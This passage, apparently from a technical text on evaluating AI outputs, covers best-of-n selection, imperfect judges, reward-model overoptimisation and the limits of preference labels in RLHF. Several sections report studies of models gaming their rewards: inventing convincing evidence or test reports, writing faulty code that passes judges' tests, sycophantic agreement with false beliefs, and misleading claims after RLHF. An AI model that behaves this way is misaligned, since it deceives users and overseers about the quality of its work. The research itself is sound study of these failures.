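Overseers need to do more than know the answer. They also have to recognise when someone has corrected a fault. In September 2026, Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend tested whether models can do this for faults that the models could not correct themselves. For their paper, *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, they had an AI model insert faults into good responses to 500 difficult requests. In one example, a database command for deleting inactive users lost the word that limited it to inactive ones, so it would have deleted every user.

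A small model then revised each faulty response twice, once with feedback about the fault and once without. The researchers selected the cases in which only the revision with feedback removed the fault, and asked a larger model, Gemini 3 Flash, which revision was better. Gemini picked the repaired version 87.7 percent of the time when it could repair the fault itself without feedback, and 72.2 percent when it could do so only with feedback.

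Don-Yehiya and colleagues take this as support for the view that models struggle to evaluate what they cannot improve. The gap of 15.5 points is substantial, but the difficulty of the cases may explain part of it, as in the study by Lin and colleagues. A fault that is hard to see will be hard both to repair and to judge. The lower figure is also well above the 50 percent expected by chance, so Gemini 3 Flash could often recognise a repair that it had not been able to make.

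The judges did worse when the larger model had also written the revisions. The stronger Gemini 3.1 Pro preferred the repaired version just 54.6 percent of the time when Gemini 3 Flash had removed the fault only with feedback. A capable model that misses a fault may still polish the rest of the response, and a judge may prefer the polished response even though the fault remains. The feedback was a single sentence, but it supplied something that neither model had found in the text.

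### Judges that can look beyond the text

A judge who only reads an output cannot detect some of its faults. *A Survey on Agent-as-a-Judge* (You, Cai and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes judges that rely on the material they are given from judges that collect evidence before they decide. An AI agent's report that it has updated a customer database may read well even if the database hasn't changed, but a judge with access to the database can check. A judge assessing medical advice may need to look up the current prescribing information, because an outdated dose can still sound right.

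Tools change which abilities a judge needs. A judge that can run refund function D doesn't have to work out what the code will do by reading it, but it still has to choose which orders to test it on and know the correct refund for each. OpenAI's automated code reviewer had such tools, and they may have contributed as much to its success as its ability to write code.

Having tools does not guarantee better verdicts. You et al. compared five judges of this kind on three benchmarks and found uneven gains. The benchmarks mostly measured agreement with preferences, which often depend on what is visible in the text, so they may not have rewarded the extra checking. Adding more judges does not necessarily add evidence either. You et al. exclude systems that merely give several copies of a model different job titles and have each repeat the same overall assessment.

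The evidence must also exist and be available to the judge. In the study by Li and Chen, a judge who could search the literature still rated some untested rewrites above the ideas that researchers had carried out. No publication could have shown whether these rewrites would work, because nobody had tried them.

The INSEAD working paper proposes documenting the process to address hidden faults of this kind, and Li and Chen describe a detailed way to do it. Researchers would record each version of an idea as the project progressed, along with the result that prompted each change and the reasoning behind it. AI agents could keep such records easily. A judge could then check the recorded order of events against experiment logs and saved versions of the code, and see whether the agent ran one experiment or twenty. The stated reasons are harder to check because, as Li and Chen acknowledge, logs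 and code versions can't confirm them.

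## What an imperfect judge does to best-of-n selection

In best-of-n selection, the user sees only the winning output, and its quality depends on the generator as well as the judge. A company that gets good work from such a system can easily give the judge too much credit.

### The judge's share of the gain

Suppose that each of the n candidates is correct with probability p, independently of the others. The coverage, or chance that at least one is correct, is then

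C = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

A judge who picks at random delivers a correct output with probability p, and a perfect judge does so with probability C. The most a judge can add is therefore C − p. If the delivered output is correct with probability A, the judge's share of the available gain is

share = (A − p) ÷ (C − p)

Here are two systems that each generate four candidates.

| | Weaker generator | Stronger generator |
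|---|---|---|
| Single candidate correct (p) | 50% | 90% |
| Coverage (C) | 93.75% | 99.99% |
| Delivered output correct (A) | 75% | 95% |
| Gain from the judge (A − p) | 25 points | 5 points |
| Judge's share of the available gain | 57% | 50% |

The second system delivers much better work, but its judge contributes less by either measure. Someone who saw only the delivered outputs would probably trust the second judge more, although picking at random would have produced correct outputs 90 percent of the time. In 66 percent of the stronger generator's sets, all four candidates are correct, so any pick succeeds. When a set contains both correct and incorrect candidates, a random pick still succeeds 71 percent of the time.

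The share depends on p and n as well as on the judge's skill. The judge from the signal detection example, with a d′ of 1.5, would capture 73 percent of the available gain with the weaker generator and 86 percent with the stronger one. This makes the second judge look worse, because a judge of constant sensitivity would have captured a larger share as the generator improved.

Treating the candidates as independent can distort the judge's share considerably. Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, analysed data in which Llama-3-8B-Instruct solved mathematics problems 27 percent of the time on average. If ten attempts were independent, coverage would be 96 percent, but it was actually 61 percent because the model almost never solved 44 of the 128 problems. If a judge raised accuracy to 40 percent by choosing among ten attempts, the formula for independent candidates would give a share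 of 19 percent instead of the correct 38 percent. To measure the share properly, a company has to check the rejected candidates too, at least for a sample of assignments.

### When more candidates help and when they hurt

Generating more candidates raises coverage but also gives the judge more chances to score one wrongly. Which effect is larger depends mainly on the outputs with the highest scores.

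Suppose a generator is right half the time and a judge gives each output a high or low score. Of every 100 outputs, 20 get the high score, and 18 of those are correct. The other 80 include 32 correct ones. If several outputs tie for the highest score, the judge picks one at random. With enough candidates, at least one will almost certainly have the high score, so the accuracy of the selected output approaches 90 percent.

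A second judge is the same except that it scores one of the wrong outputs in every 100 above all the others, perhaps because that output includes an impressive but invented test report.

| Candidates | Coverage (%) | Correct with the first judge (%) | Correct with the flawed judge (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| 4 | 94 | 70 | 67 |
| 16 | over 99.9 | 89 | 75 |
| 64 | over 99.9 | 90 | 47 |
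| 256 | over 99.9 | 90 | 7 |

The flawed judge does best with 11 candidates, when 77 percent of the delivered outputs are correct. Beyond that, adding candidates mostly raises the chance that the set contains one of the rare outputs the judge overrates.

Given one correct and one incorrect output, the first judge picks the correct one 66 percent of the time and the flawed judge does so 65 percent of the time. A test on a few hundred pairs would hardly distinguish them, but with 256 candidates the first judge nearly always picks a correct output and the flawed judge nearly always picks an incorrect one. A good record on pairs is therefore weak evidence of how well a judge will choose among many candidates.

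Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, give a general account of this. With few candidates, it matters most whether correct outputs score higher on average. With many, the highest-scoring correct output competes with the highest-scoring wrong one, so the spread of the scores matters more. If both groups' scores follow normal distributions and the wrong outputs vary more, accuracy eventually falls even when correct outputs have the higher average. The wrong outputs catch up at roughly

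n* = exp[(μ<sub>c</sub> − μ<sub>w</sub>)² ÷ (2(σ<sub>w</sub> − σ<sub>c</sub>)²)]

where μ is the average score, σ is the standard deviation, and c and w stand for correct and wrong outputs.

Suppose correct outputs score 1.5 points higher on average than wrong ones, and their scores have a standard deviation of 1. If the wrong outputs' scores have a standard deviation of 1.5, the top-scoring wrong output catches up with the top-scoring correct one at about 90 candidates. With a standard deviation of 2, this happens at about three candidates. With 1.2, it takes more than a trillion, so a small difference in spread may never matter in practice.

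Yano and colleagues also tested six reward models on existing sets of 10,000 responses per problem, covering 2,878 problem-generator combinations. Correct responses had higher average scores, but the scores of wrong responses often varied more. This pattern makes accuracy rise and then fall as n grows.

### Overoptimisation

Overoptimisation means selecting so strongly by an imperfect score that true quality falls. To measure it without paying people for huge numbers of judgements, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, used a reward model with 6 billion parameters as the standard of true quality. They trained smaller reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, on the large model's labels for pairs of responses. A small model then chose the best of n responses, and the large one scored the winner.

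As n grew, the score from the large model first rose and then fell. It followed the formula

true score = d(α − βd), with d = √(ln n − (n − 1)/n)

The variable d measures how far selection has moved the outputs away from what the generator usually produces. The constant α reflects how fast quality improves at first, and β reflects how strongly the judge's errors reduce it. Gao and colleagues chose this formula using results for up to 1,000 candidates, and it then predicted the results for up to 60,000.

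The decline can be very slow, because d grows slowly with n. If quality peaks at 100 candidates, the formula implies that the whole gain disappears only at about 5 million candidates. With the flawed judge in the table, the gain disappeared much sooner because the outputs it scored highest were always wrong.

Small reward models chose better when trained on more labels, but with fewer than about 2,000 labels they were hardly better than chance. A larger generator produced better responses and gained less from selection, although quality peaked at almost the same n. A weakness of the experiment is that the standard was itself an AI model, so any fault it could not detect did not count. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) used a similar design with a 70-billion-parameter standard and proposes a new formula that closely fits its results, including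 those for best-of-n.

The output that best-of-n selects tends to be overrated, but it can still be better than the alternatives. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues, 2025) compares best-of-n to an auction, where the highest bidder is often the one who most overestimated the item's worth. Gao and colleagues show that if the score is true quality plus independent, normally distributed noise, the winner's expected quality keeps rising with its score. If noise and true quality have equal variance, half of the winner's apparent advantage is real on average. Overoptimisation, where quality falls, requires a different kind of error, such as the judge being especially unreliable about unusual outputs.

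### Plateaus and continued gains

The accuracy of selected answers can also level off as the number of attempts grows. In *Large Language Monkeys*, Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) had models attempt each problem up to 10,000 times. Between 100 and 10,000 attempts, Llama-3-8B-Instruct's coverage, the share of problems with at least one correct attempt, rose from 82.9 to 98.44 percent on a set of mathematics problems. The researchers tried selecting the most common answer, the answer a reward model scored highest, and a combination of the two. Over the same range, the largest gain in accuracy from any of these methods was from 40.50 to 41.41 percent.

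If a single attempt solves 27 percent of these problems, as Iyengar reports, the share of the available gain that the judge captured fell from about 24 to 20 percent, while accuracy rose slightly. Brown and colleagues read the reasoning behind 105 correct answers to an easier set of problems and found it sound in more than 90 percent of cases. So at least on the easier set, most correct answers were not lucky guesses, and a better judge would have had sound reasoning to recognise.

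Whether large n helps or hurts can depend on the judge alone. In *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, Huang, Block and colleagues (2025) had one small generator produce 8,192 candidate answers to each of a set of school mathematics problems. Selecting with the smallest of four reward models lowered accuracy by 5.6 percent relative to unselected answers, while selecting with the largest raised it by 13.1 percent. They also proved that a reward model with a small average error can still do great harm, because selection favors the few outputs where the error is large. In the worst case, the harm grows with the square root of n, so 100 times as many candidates can do ten times as much harm.

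More candidates also helped in *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (2026), where AI judges chose among answers to open-ended questions. The average gain over a single answer rose from 7.8 points with four candidates to 17.2 with 40. A separate model graded the winners, but it came from the same family as one of the judges, so the two may have shared some mistaken preferences. Forty candidates is also far fewer than the thousands used in some of the other experiments.

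### Executable tests

One remedy is to replace the judge's impression with automated tests, which can make selection far more effective for code. Brown and colleagues found that a model solved 15.9 percent of a set of real software problems with one attempt, and 56 percent with 250 attempts and tests to select among them.

Using tests this way assumes that they cover the ways the work can fail. Suppose every correct program passes, along with 10 percent of the wrong ones. If 30 percent of the generator's programs are correct, about 81 percent of those that pass will be correct. If only 5 percent are correct, that figure drops to about 34 percent. Generating more programs raises the chance that one will pass, but not the chance that a passing program is correct. In the refund example, function D would pass every time if none of the test orders had an earlier partial refund.

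*The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2024) measured this limit by selecting programs with a benchmark's original tests and grading them with a much larger set. Programs that passed the original tests were more often wrong if a weaker model had written them. For some weak models, even unlimited attempts would not have matched a single attempt by GPT-4o.

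A stronger generator's mistakes, however, are harder to catch. On the same benchmark, Iyengar found that the original tests accepted 1.5 percent of the wrong programs by an old, weak model but 31 percent of those by GPT-4o. These findings are compatible because the weak model writes many more wrong programs. Still, a company that upgrades its generator cannot assume that its old tests will catch errors as well as before.

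Stroebl and colleagues then counted each correct program as a benefit of 1 and varied the penalty for delivering a faulty one. Even if computation was free, the best number of attempts was often below ten, and sometimes zero. Easy problems tend to produce a passing program early, so the problems that need many attempts are mostly hard ones, where a passing program is more likely to be wrong. If 80 percent of passing programs are correct, delivering them is worthwhile as long as the penalty for a faulty program is less than four times the benefit of a correct one. If only 40 percent are correct, the penalty has to be less than two-thirds of the benefit.

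Tests can also reject correct programs. Brown and colleagues found that 11.3 percent of the software problems had tests that could give different results for the same program. Of 122 programming contest problems, 35 had supposedly correct solutions that failed the tests, often because the tests allowed only one of several valid outputs. Rejecting a correct program matters less if the generator can produce another that passes, but selecting with such tests also favours programs that happen to match the tests' quirks.

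### Several judges

Combining judges works best when they make different mistakes. Iyengar had eight AI judges assess answers to mathematics problems and found that a third of the wrong answers were each accepted by at least six judges. Taking the majority of nine verdicts, each from a randomly chosen judge, changed final accuracy by at most 0.3 points compared with a single verdict. On difficult science questions, where the judges agreed less on wrong answers, nine verdicts raised accuracy by 1.2 points with four candidate answers and by 4.8 points with 64.

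A simple average also gives every judge equal weight, even if some are better than others. *Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers* (Saad-Falcon, Buchanan and colleagues, 2025) combined 33 judges and reward models and found that giving the better ones more weight raised accuracy by up to 11.2 points over a simple average. But those weights came from a large set of answers already labeled right or wrong, and accuracy fell sharply when only 1 percent of the labels were available.

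Their method, Weaver, instead estimates each judge's accuracy largely from how often the judges agree. This assumes that once we know whether an answer is correct, one judge's verdict doesn't help predict another's. If several judges share a weakness, their agreement will make them all look more reliable than they are. Saad-Falcon and colleagues nevertheless report large gains over simple averaging and majority voting. When Iyengar selected answers by Weaver's scores, accuracy on mathematics was 86 to 93 percent, compared with about 81 percent for the AI judges. On the science questions it was about 43 percent, below the 46 to 49 percent from a single judge's verdict. *FUSE* (2026), another method for combining judges without labels, starts from the related problem that a judge may be strong on one question and weak on the next.

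It may also help to limit what a judge can overrule. In *When the Judge Should Not Decide* (2026), a judge that could choose freely added roughly nothing to a majority vote among the candidates. When the same judge had to meet set requirements for evidence, it did better and never replaced a correct answer with an incorrect one. This approach assumes someone can specify in advance what evidence should count, and the result still needs replication.

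### Fewer candidates or softer selection

A smaller n leaves fewer chances for a rare, overrated output to appear. For the flawed judge in the table, reducing n from 256 to 16 would raise accuracy from 7 to 75 percent. This approach assumes that the judge is reliable on the outputs the generator usually produces and that someone can find a good n.

Khalaf and colleagues propose finding the best n by comparing the judge's scores with true scores on a sample. They prove that, under fairly general conditions, true quality has at most one turning point as n grows, which makes a peak easier to locate. But the method needs a source of true scores, such as people or a slower and better judge, and the best n may change with the task.

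Yano and colleagues avoid the need for true scores by looking for two groups in the judge's own scores. Their method treats the higher-scoring group as correct and stops generating candidates when the lower group's wider spread suggests that more would reduce accuracy. It needs at least 32 candidates before it can stop. Where accuracy would otherwise have declined, the method improved it and used fewer candidates. It would fail if the generator often made a mistake that the judge scored highly, because the higher-scoring group would then contain wrong answers.

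Another option is to generate many candidates but not always take the top one. *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (2026) analyses a method that, in its ideal form, picks at random from all outputs above a cutoff. If the flawed judge picked at random from the top 21 percent of outputs, it would pick a correct one about 86 percent of the time (18 in 21) with any large number of candidates. This is better than the judge's best result under ordinary selection.

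This works because overrated outputs are rare, so they make up only a small part of the group above the cutoff. It would not help if they made up most of that group, and with a very good judge it can lower quality somewhat by passing over the best output. Huang and colleagues tested a related method that favors outputs with higher scores but does not always choose the top one. With the smallest reward model, it turned the 5.6 percent loss into a gain of 0.9 percent, which was within the margin of error. With the largest, the gain was 12.4 percent instead of 13.1. These results are for the method's best setting, so a company that had to guess the setting might do less well.

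### Abstaining

All the remedies described so far return an output when the judge finds at least one candidate acceptable, and most return one even when it finds none. A system can instead abstain when no candidate scores above a threshold. How much this helps depends on what happens next, such as whether a person takes over the work.

Iyengar tested thresholds for accepting fixes from an AI agent that works on real software problems. A model judge estimated whether each fix was correct. With one attempt per problem, the agent solved 32.5 percent. Rejecting fixes that the judge rated below 0.5 lowered this to 25.1 percent, because the judge rejected some correct fixes and the agent had no second attempt. The best policy was no threshold with one attempt, a lenient threshold with two, and a stricter threshold with four or more.

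This counts abstaining as no better than delivering a faulty fix, but a company may prefer no fix to a faulty one. If the threshold also stopped faulty fixes on 30 percent of the problems, it would be worth using when a faulty fix cost the company more than about a quarter of what a correct one was worth.

A fixed threshold is also reliable only if a given score means the same thing across assignments and generators. Iyengar compared two generators using 19 reward models. With a fixed threshold, 16 of the reward models accepted wrong answers from the stronger generator more often than from the weaker one. When he reset the threshold for each generator so that 90 percent of its correct answers would pass, only nine did. A company would therefore need to check its threshold against known answers whenever it changed the generator.

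Even a carefully set threshold would not catch the flawed judge's worst mistakes, because the wrong outputs it rates highest would pass any threshold low enough to accept a correct one.

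## What preference labels record and leave out

The reward models that pick winners in best-of-n learn from preference labels. Suppose a judge at the shop compares refund functions C and D and clicks on D. The label records the assignment, both functions and the judge's preference for D. It leaves out why the judge chose D, how much better D seemed, and whether the judge would have let either function go live.

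In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a reward model learns from thousands of these labels and then scores the generator's new outputs, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. People never see most of the outputs the reward model scores.

### From choices to scores

Developers usually turn choices into scores with the Bradley–Terry model, which two statisticians published in 1952. It gives each output a score r, and the probability that a judge prefers output a to output b is

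P(a preferred to b) = σ(r(a) − r(b))

where σ(x) = 1 ÷ (1 + e<sup>−x</sup>) is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. Two outputs with equal scores each win half the time. An output that scores one point higher than another wins 73 percent of the time, and one that scores three points higher wins 95 percent.

Training adjusts the scores to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. Each label raises the preferred output's score and lowers the other's, and the change is larger when the model gave that choice a lower probability. If the model gives D a 73 percent chance of beating C, a label for C moves the scores almost three times as far as one for D.

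The formula uses only the difference between the scores. Adding the same amount k to both changes nothing:

(r(a) + k) − (r(b) + k) = r(a) − r(b)

The shop's labels therefore cannot show whether both programs were good or both were bad. They fit scores of 3 for C and 4 for D as well as they fit scores of −7 for C and −6 for D. If the shop released every program with a score above zero, it would release both in the first case and neither in the second.

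*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, points out that the added amount can also differ from one assignment to the next. A refund function that scores 4 is therefore not necessarily better than a summary that scores 2. A developer needs a separate calibration step to read a score as a probability of being correct, according to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026). For example, the developer could check a sample of outputs and record what share are correct at each score.

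Preference labels don't record an output's absolute quality. This does little harm in training, because RLHF typically compares each output's score with the average for the same assignment, so adding the same amount to every score has no effect. It becomes a problem when someone treats a high score as approval of the output.

### How much better, and why it matters

The gap between two scores measures how consistently judges preferred one output, which may have little to do with how much better it was. Suppose nearly every judge notices a spelling mistake in a message to customers, and the version with the mistake loses 95 percent of comparisons with the correct one. Its score will be about 2.9 points lower. If few judges notice that a program ignores earlier refunds, and the program loses only 60 percent of comparisons with a correct one, the gap will be about 0.4 points.

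Preference labels don't record how much better the preferred output is, so they can steer training towards the wrong habits even when every label is correct. For example, suppose a coding model can either write quickly or check its work at length. On two assignments out of three, the quick version is slightly better, worth 10 points against 9, because the checks clutter the code. On the third, the quick version fails and scores 0, while the careful one still scores 9. Judges will prefer quick work two times out of three, although careful work averages 9 points and quick work 6.7. If the model can't tell the assignments apart in advance, it should always be careful, but training on the labels favours always being quick.

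*The Limits of Preference Data for Post-Training* (Zhao, Dai and Awasthi, 2025) proves that even with unlimited, error-free preference labels, any training method can produce a model much worse than the best one it could have reached. In the worst case, the shortfall grows at least as fast as the square root of the number of strategies the model can choose from. The shortfall in ordinary training may be far smaller, but collecting more labels of the same kind cannot rule out the worst case.

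Developers also discard some of the information that judges provide. *Building Legal Reward Models for Grounding and Abstention* (2026) compared responses to legal questions, some of which could not be answered from the supplied documents. It dropped all ties, which left 1,220 of 3,600 comparisons. On an unanswerable question, declining to answer beat attempting an answer, but two attempts tied, so dropping ties removed the evidence that both were wrong to try. Judges for HelpSteer2-Preference could mark that neither response was valid, but the developers excluded those cases when they cleaned the data.

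### Random mistakes and shared mistakes

Every large set of labels contains mistakes, and more labels can correct some of them. Suppose each judge independently picks the worse output 30 percent of the time. The majority of three judges will be right on 78 percent of pairs, and the majority of eleven on 92 percent.

Suppose that in one pair in ten, the tidier-looking output has a fault that most judges overlook, such as the missing rule on earlier refunds. On these pairs, each judge picks the faulty output 70 percent of the time.

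| Labels per pair | Majority correct on ordinary pairs (%) | Majority correct on pairs with the overlooked fault (%) | Majority correct on all pairs (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70 | 30 | 66 |
| 3 | 78 | 22 | 73 |
| 11 | 92 | 8 | 84 |
| 101 | over 99.9 | under 0.1 | 90 |

The extra labels raise overall accuracy from 66 to 90 percent, but on the pairs with the overlooked fault, they turn an unreliable answer into one that is almost always wrong. A reward model that learns from many similar pairs averages over them in much the same way, so it will also learn to score faulty outputs higher. Training with that reward model then makes such outputs more common, and the shared mistake can come to affect far more than one pair in ten.

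A well-known example is sycophancy, where a model endorses a user's false belief. If judges tend to prefer answers that agree with them, the reward model will give such answers high scores. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) formalizes this and measures how often a model agrees with false beliefs as training or best-of-n selection optimizes more strongly for high scores.

There is some evidence that real labelling errors are partly systematic. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, examined two datasets and found that judges' inconsistencies leaned in particular directions. Removing the most inconsistent judges reversed the majority verdict on harmfulness for 18.6 percent of prompts and moved average ratings by more than 13 points out of 100. The choice of judges can therefore change the labels a great deal, though these results don't show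 which verdicts were right.

People may also hold their preferences only weakly. *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) reports an experiment in which people chose between two unfamiliar texts and then had their choices secretly swapped. They failed to notice 91 percent of the swaps.

Wu also corrupted some of the labels used to train reward models. Corrupting between a sixth and a third of the labels halved the strength of the reward signal but hardly changed accuracy on pairs. The Bradley–Terry formula shows how this can happen. If judges prefer D to C 95 percent of the time, the gap between their scores is 2.9. Reversing a sixth of the labels at random lowers that share to 80 percent and the gap to 1.4, but accuracy on the pair doesn't change because D still scores higher.

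### Training that makes wrong answers more convincing

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) ran an early test of whether training on imperfect feedback makes a model's mistakes harder for people to catch. They trained small models on two tasks and had people judge outputs from before and after training. In the reading task, a model chose one of two answers to a question about a long story and argued for it, and judges had three minutes to decide which answer was correct. In the programming task, students experienced in Python had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct, and could write and run tests.

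| Task and source of the reward | Wrong answers accepted before training (%) | Wrong answers accepted after training (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Reading, people's verdicts on single answers | 41.0 | 65.1 |
| Reading, preference labels from a public chatbot site | 46.7 | 70.2 |
| Programming, two simple automated tests | 29.6 | 47.9 |

Judges accepted more wrong answers from the models after training. Wen and colleagues give the increases as 24.1 percent for reading and 18.3 percent for programming, but these are percentage points, and the relative increase was about 60 percent in each case. Training hardly made the models more accurate. The trained models often invented more convincing evidence or wrote programs that were harder to read, and their faulty programs could pass every test a judge wrote.

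Only the middle row involved preference labels. Human judges in a pilot study had relied on a few simple tests, so the programming reward imitated them by checking whether a program passed the two easiest tests available. The result is therefore evidence more about imperfect feedback in general than about pairwise comparisons.

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll also describe a serious problem with the reading results in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* The reward models were never given the story, so they could only reward arguments that sounded right. The model in training received a shortened story, which in 86 to 88 percent of cases lacked the information needed to answer. When Chandna and colleagues supplied the full text, used a newer model and had it reason step by step, accuracy in the set-up with preference labels rose from 49 to 72 percent during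 training.

Wen and colleagues replied that limited information is realistic for human evaluation, since busy people can't read everything either. That is fair for judges, but a developer would normally give the model being trained enough text to find the answer. The critics did not repeat the study with human judges, and they corrected only one of the three set-ups. The programming task had a smaller problem, with the assignment too long for the model's input in about a third of cases. On balance, the experiment shows that training can make mistakes more convincing when the reward cannot detect whether an answer is correct, but its figures are a poor guide to the size of the effect in ordinary RLHF.

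*Machine Bullshit* (2025), a later study, found a similar pattern when it compared a model before and after RLHF. After training, more than 80 percent of the model's responses got the highest satisfaction rating, a substantial increase. In a test that used a marketplace scenario, the model also made more unverified claims and more true but misleading statements.

### Agreement between judges

Developers often check labels by measuring how often judges agree, because they have no answer key. But two judges who overlook earlier refunds might both wrongly prefer the tidy function D to an untidy one that handles every case correctly. And two judges who are each right 80 percent of the time agree on only 68 percent of pairs if their mistakes are independent.

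Even experts often disagree about which output is better. For *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026), three experts judged each of 5,651 pairs of research reports. Any two of them agreed 71.4 percent of the time. Corrected for chance, agreement was 0.50 for law and regulation and 0.35 for the arts.

A model trained on these labels could be more accurate than 71.4 percent, which the researchers treat as a practical upper limit. If each expert independently shared the prevailing expert view on 83 percent of pairs, they would agree with each other about as often as observed. A model that always gave the prevailing view would then match any one expert 83 percent of the time and the majority of three experts 92 percent of the time.

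*Leveraging a four-quadrant approach for evaluating Redpine Science* (2026) reports that two AI judges agreed with human experts at 0.59 and 0.55 on a chance-corrected scale, while the experts agreed with each other at 0.48. A judge whose opinions are near the middle of a group's will usually agree with the members more than the members agree with each other, so the researchers describe the result as alignment with a noisy panel rather than superiority to it.

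Researchers can't easily establish whether experts give better labels than other people when the experts' own labels are the standard. *Whose Gold?* (2026) examines 10,461 comparisons that two experts and two crowdworkers each judged on a five-point scale. The two experts disagreed 50.1 percent of the time, although a five-point scale allows more ways to disagree than a simple choice does. Experts and crowdworkers also differed substantially on individual pairs, but both groups ranked the six models in the same order.

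A company that only wants to know which of six models people prefer may therefore do well enough with crowdworkers. But the matching rankings don't show that the two groups would catch the same faults in any given output. By the study's estimate, disagreements of this size would change a ranking of ten models 86 percent of the time.

### Accurate reward models and good training results

Developers commonly test a reward model by counting how often it ranks a better output above a worse one. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) examined how well such a test predicts results in use. Each question had one correct response among four, except for a set of questions with several correct responses. Across 113 reward models, test scores had a correlation of 0.87 with the quality of the outputs the models selected from 16 candidates.

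Test scores predicted the results of training much less well. Malik and colleagues used 17 reward models to train copies of one generator. Very weak reward models gave poorer results, but those scoring from about 50 to 68 did about equally well if they matched the generator. Some of the highest-scoring reward models produced worse generators because they came from a different model family or had learned from different kinds of prompts.

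Best-of-n uses only the order of a reward model's scores, whereas training also depends on the distances between them. A reward model that scores four functions 0.501, 0.502, 0.503 and 0.504 may rank them perfectly, but training on those scores moves the generator almost no closer to producing the best one. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proves that a perfectly accurate reward model can train a generator far more slowly than an inaccurate one that spreads its scores more widely. In the paper's experiments, an imperfect reward model sometimes worked better than the true reward.

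Some ranking errors can help. Suppose a generator often writes functions like D and rarely writes a fully correct one. Training can get stuck on functions like D because they are common and score fairly well. A reward model that wrongly gave them very low scores could push the generator towards the correct version sooner. Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, prove this for a simplified form of training. They also designed measures of accuracy that count harmful errors more heavily. These usually predicted training results better than ordinary accuracy did, but were still sometimes weak predictors.

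The reasons behind a reward model's choices may matter more than how many choices are correct. In *R-Align*, Lai, Huang and colleagues (2026) compared two AI judges that explain their choices. The judges' accuracy differed by less than one percentage point on each of three tests. Each judge supplied the reward for training a copy of the same generator. One copy improved and the other got much worse, although both earned steadily higher rewards.

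The two judges' explanations differed more than their choices did. On one of the tests, the judge that led to the bad result had unsound reasons for 59 percent of its correct choices, compared with 40 percent for the other judge. In one example, a user says that a presentation went terribly, and a judge correctly prefers a sympathetic reply to a cold, clinical one, but only because the sympathetic reply has bullet points. A generator can easily learn to add bullet points without becoming more sympathetic.

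Lai and colleagues then counted a choice as correct only if the judge's reason was also sound. This score correlated between 0.92 and 0.96 with the quality of the trained generators, while ordinary accuracy correlated between 0.22 and 0.38. These correlations come from only a handful of judges, whose accuracies on one test all lay between 73 and 76 percent. Such a narrow range weakens a correlation, as it did for the experienced engineers earlier. The new score also depends on another AI model, which wrote the reference explanations and decided which reasons were sound. Still, the two judges with nearly equal accuracy and opposite results are good evidence that a record of correct picks can leave out something important.

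### Recording more than a choice

A judge can record more than which output they prefer. The table shows what a judge who had noticed the problem with earlier refunds might write when comparing C and D.

| Kind of label | What it could record | Main extra cost |
|---|---|---|
| Pairwise preference | D is better than C | None |
| Rating against a standard | D gets 4 out of 10, C gets 3, and the pass mark is 7 | Getting judges to use the scale alike |
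| "Both bad" option | D is better, but neither is acceptable | Deciding what is acceptable |
| Located error | The line in D that ignores earlier refunds | Searching for the fault |
| Written correction | The missing line of code | Writing and testing a repair |
| Expert rubric | D fails the requirement to subtract earlier refunds | Experts' time to write and update the requirements |

Ratings record how good a judge thinks each item is, which preference labels leave out, but people use scales very differently. In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026), a study of expert judgements of beauty, judges' average ratings ranged from 2.30 to 3.65 on a five-point scale. One judge gave the lowest or highest rating 10 percent of the time, and another 81 percent. The judges' rankings agreed more closely when they compared two items directly.

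A "both bad" option is probably the cheapest improvement. Rho and Lee (2025), in *Best of mini-N in-loop Sampling*, let the judge reject every candidate and fix the score of rejection at zero. For two candidates, the probability of choosing a becomes

P(a) = e<sup>r(a)</sup> ÷ (1 + e<sup>r(a)</sup> + e<sup>r(b)</sup>)

The judge will reject both candidates about 9 percent of the time if they score 2 and 1, and about 67 percent of the time if they score −1 and −2. An ordinary preference label could not distinguish these cases, because the better candidate would win 73 percent of the time in each. Rho and Lee used the new scores to stop a best-of-n system from delivering anything that seemed unacceptable, and report 70 percent fewer false acceptances than with ordinary best-of-n.

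The option works only if developers keep the rejections in their original proportion. Deleting half of them to balance the data would raise every score by about 0.7, so some unacceptable outputs would appear acceptable. The scores also depend on what the judges notice. The shop's original judge would have accepted D even with a button for rejecting it.

Marked errors and written corrections are more informative than preference labels because another person can check them. A judge who prefers D for its bullet points has to reveal that when asked what is wrong with C. A correction also shows whether the judge understood the error well enough to fix it. But both take longer than clicking on the better output. Lai and colleagues note that datasets with detailed human critiques are scarce, which is why they had an AI model write most of their reference explanations.

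A rubric, by contrast, can supply knowledge that the judge lacks. If an expert lists earlier refunds as a requirement, a judge who would never have thought of them can check for them. Most of the work comes at the start. *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale* (Goldfarb, Hall and colleagues, 2026) drew on several hundred hours of interviews with experts in various fields to develop written standards for AI judges. When experts applied the standards to AI answers about the news, their chance-corrected agreement ranged from 0.69 to 0.83. AI judges that followed the standards came closer to the experts' verdicts on sources than models without them. The researchers' company builds such evaluations, so it has an interest in the result. Also, if a rubric omits a requirement, every judge that uses it will inherit the omission.

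### The case for plain comparisons

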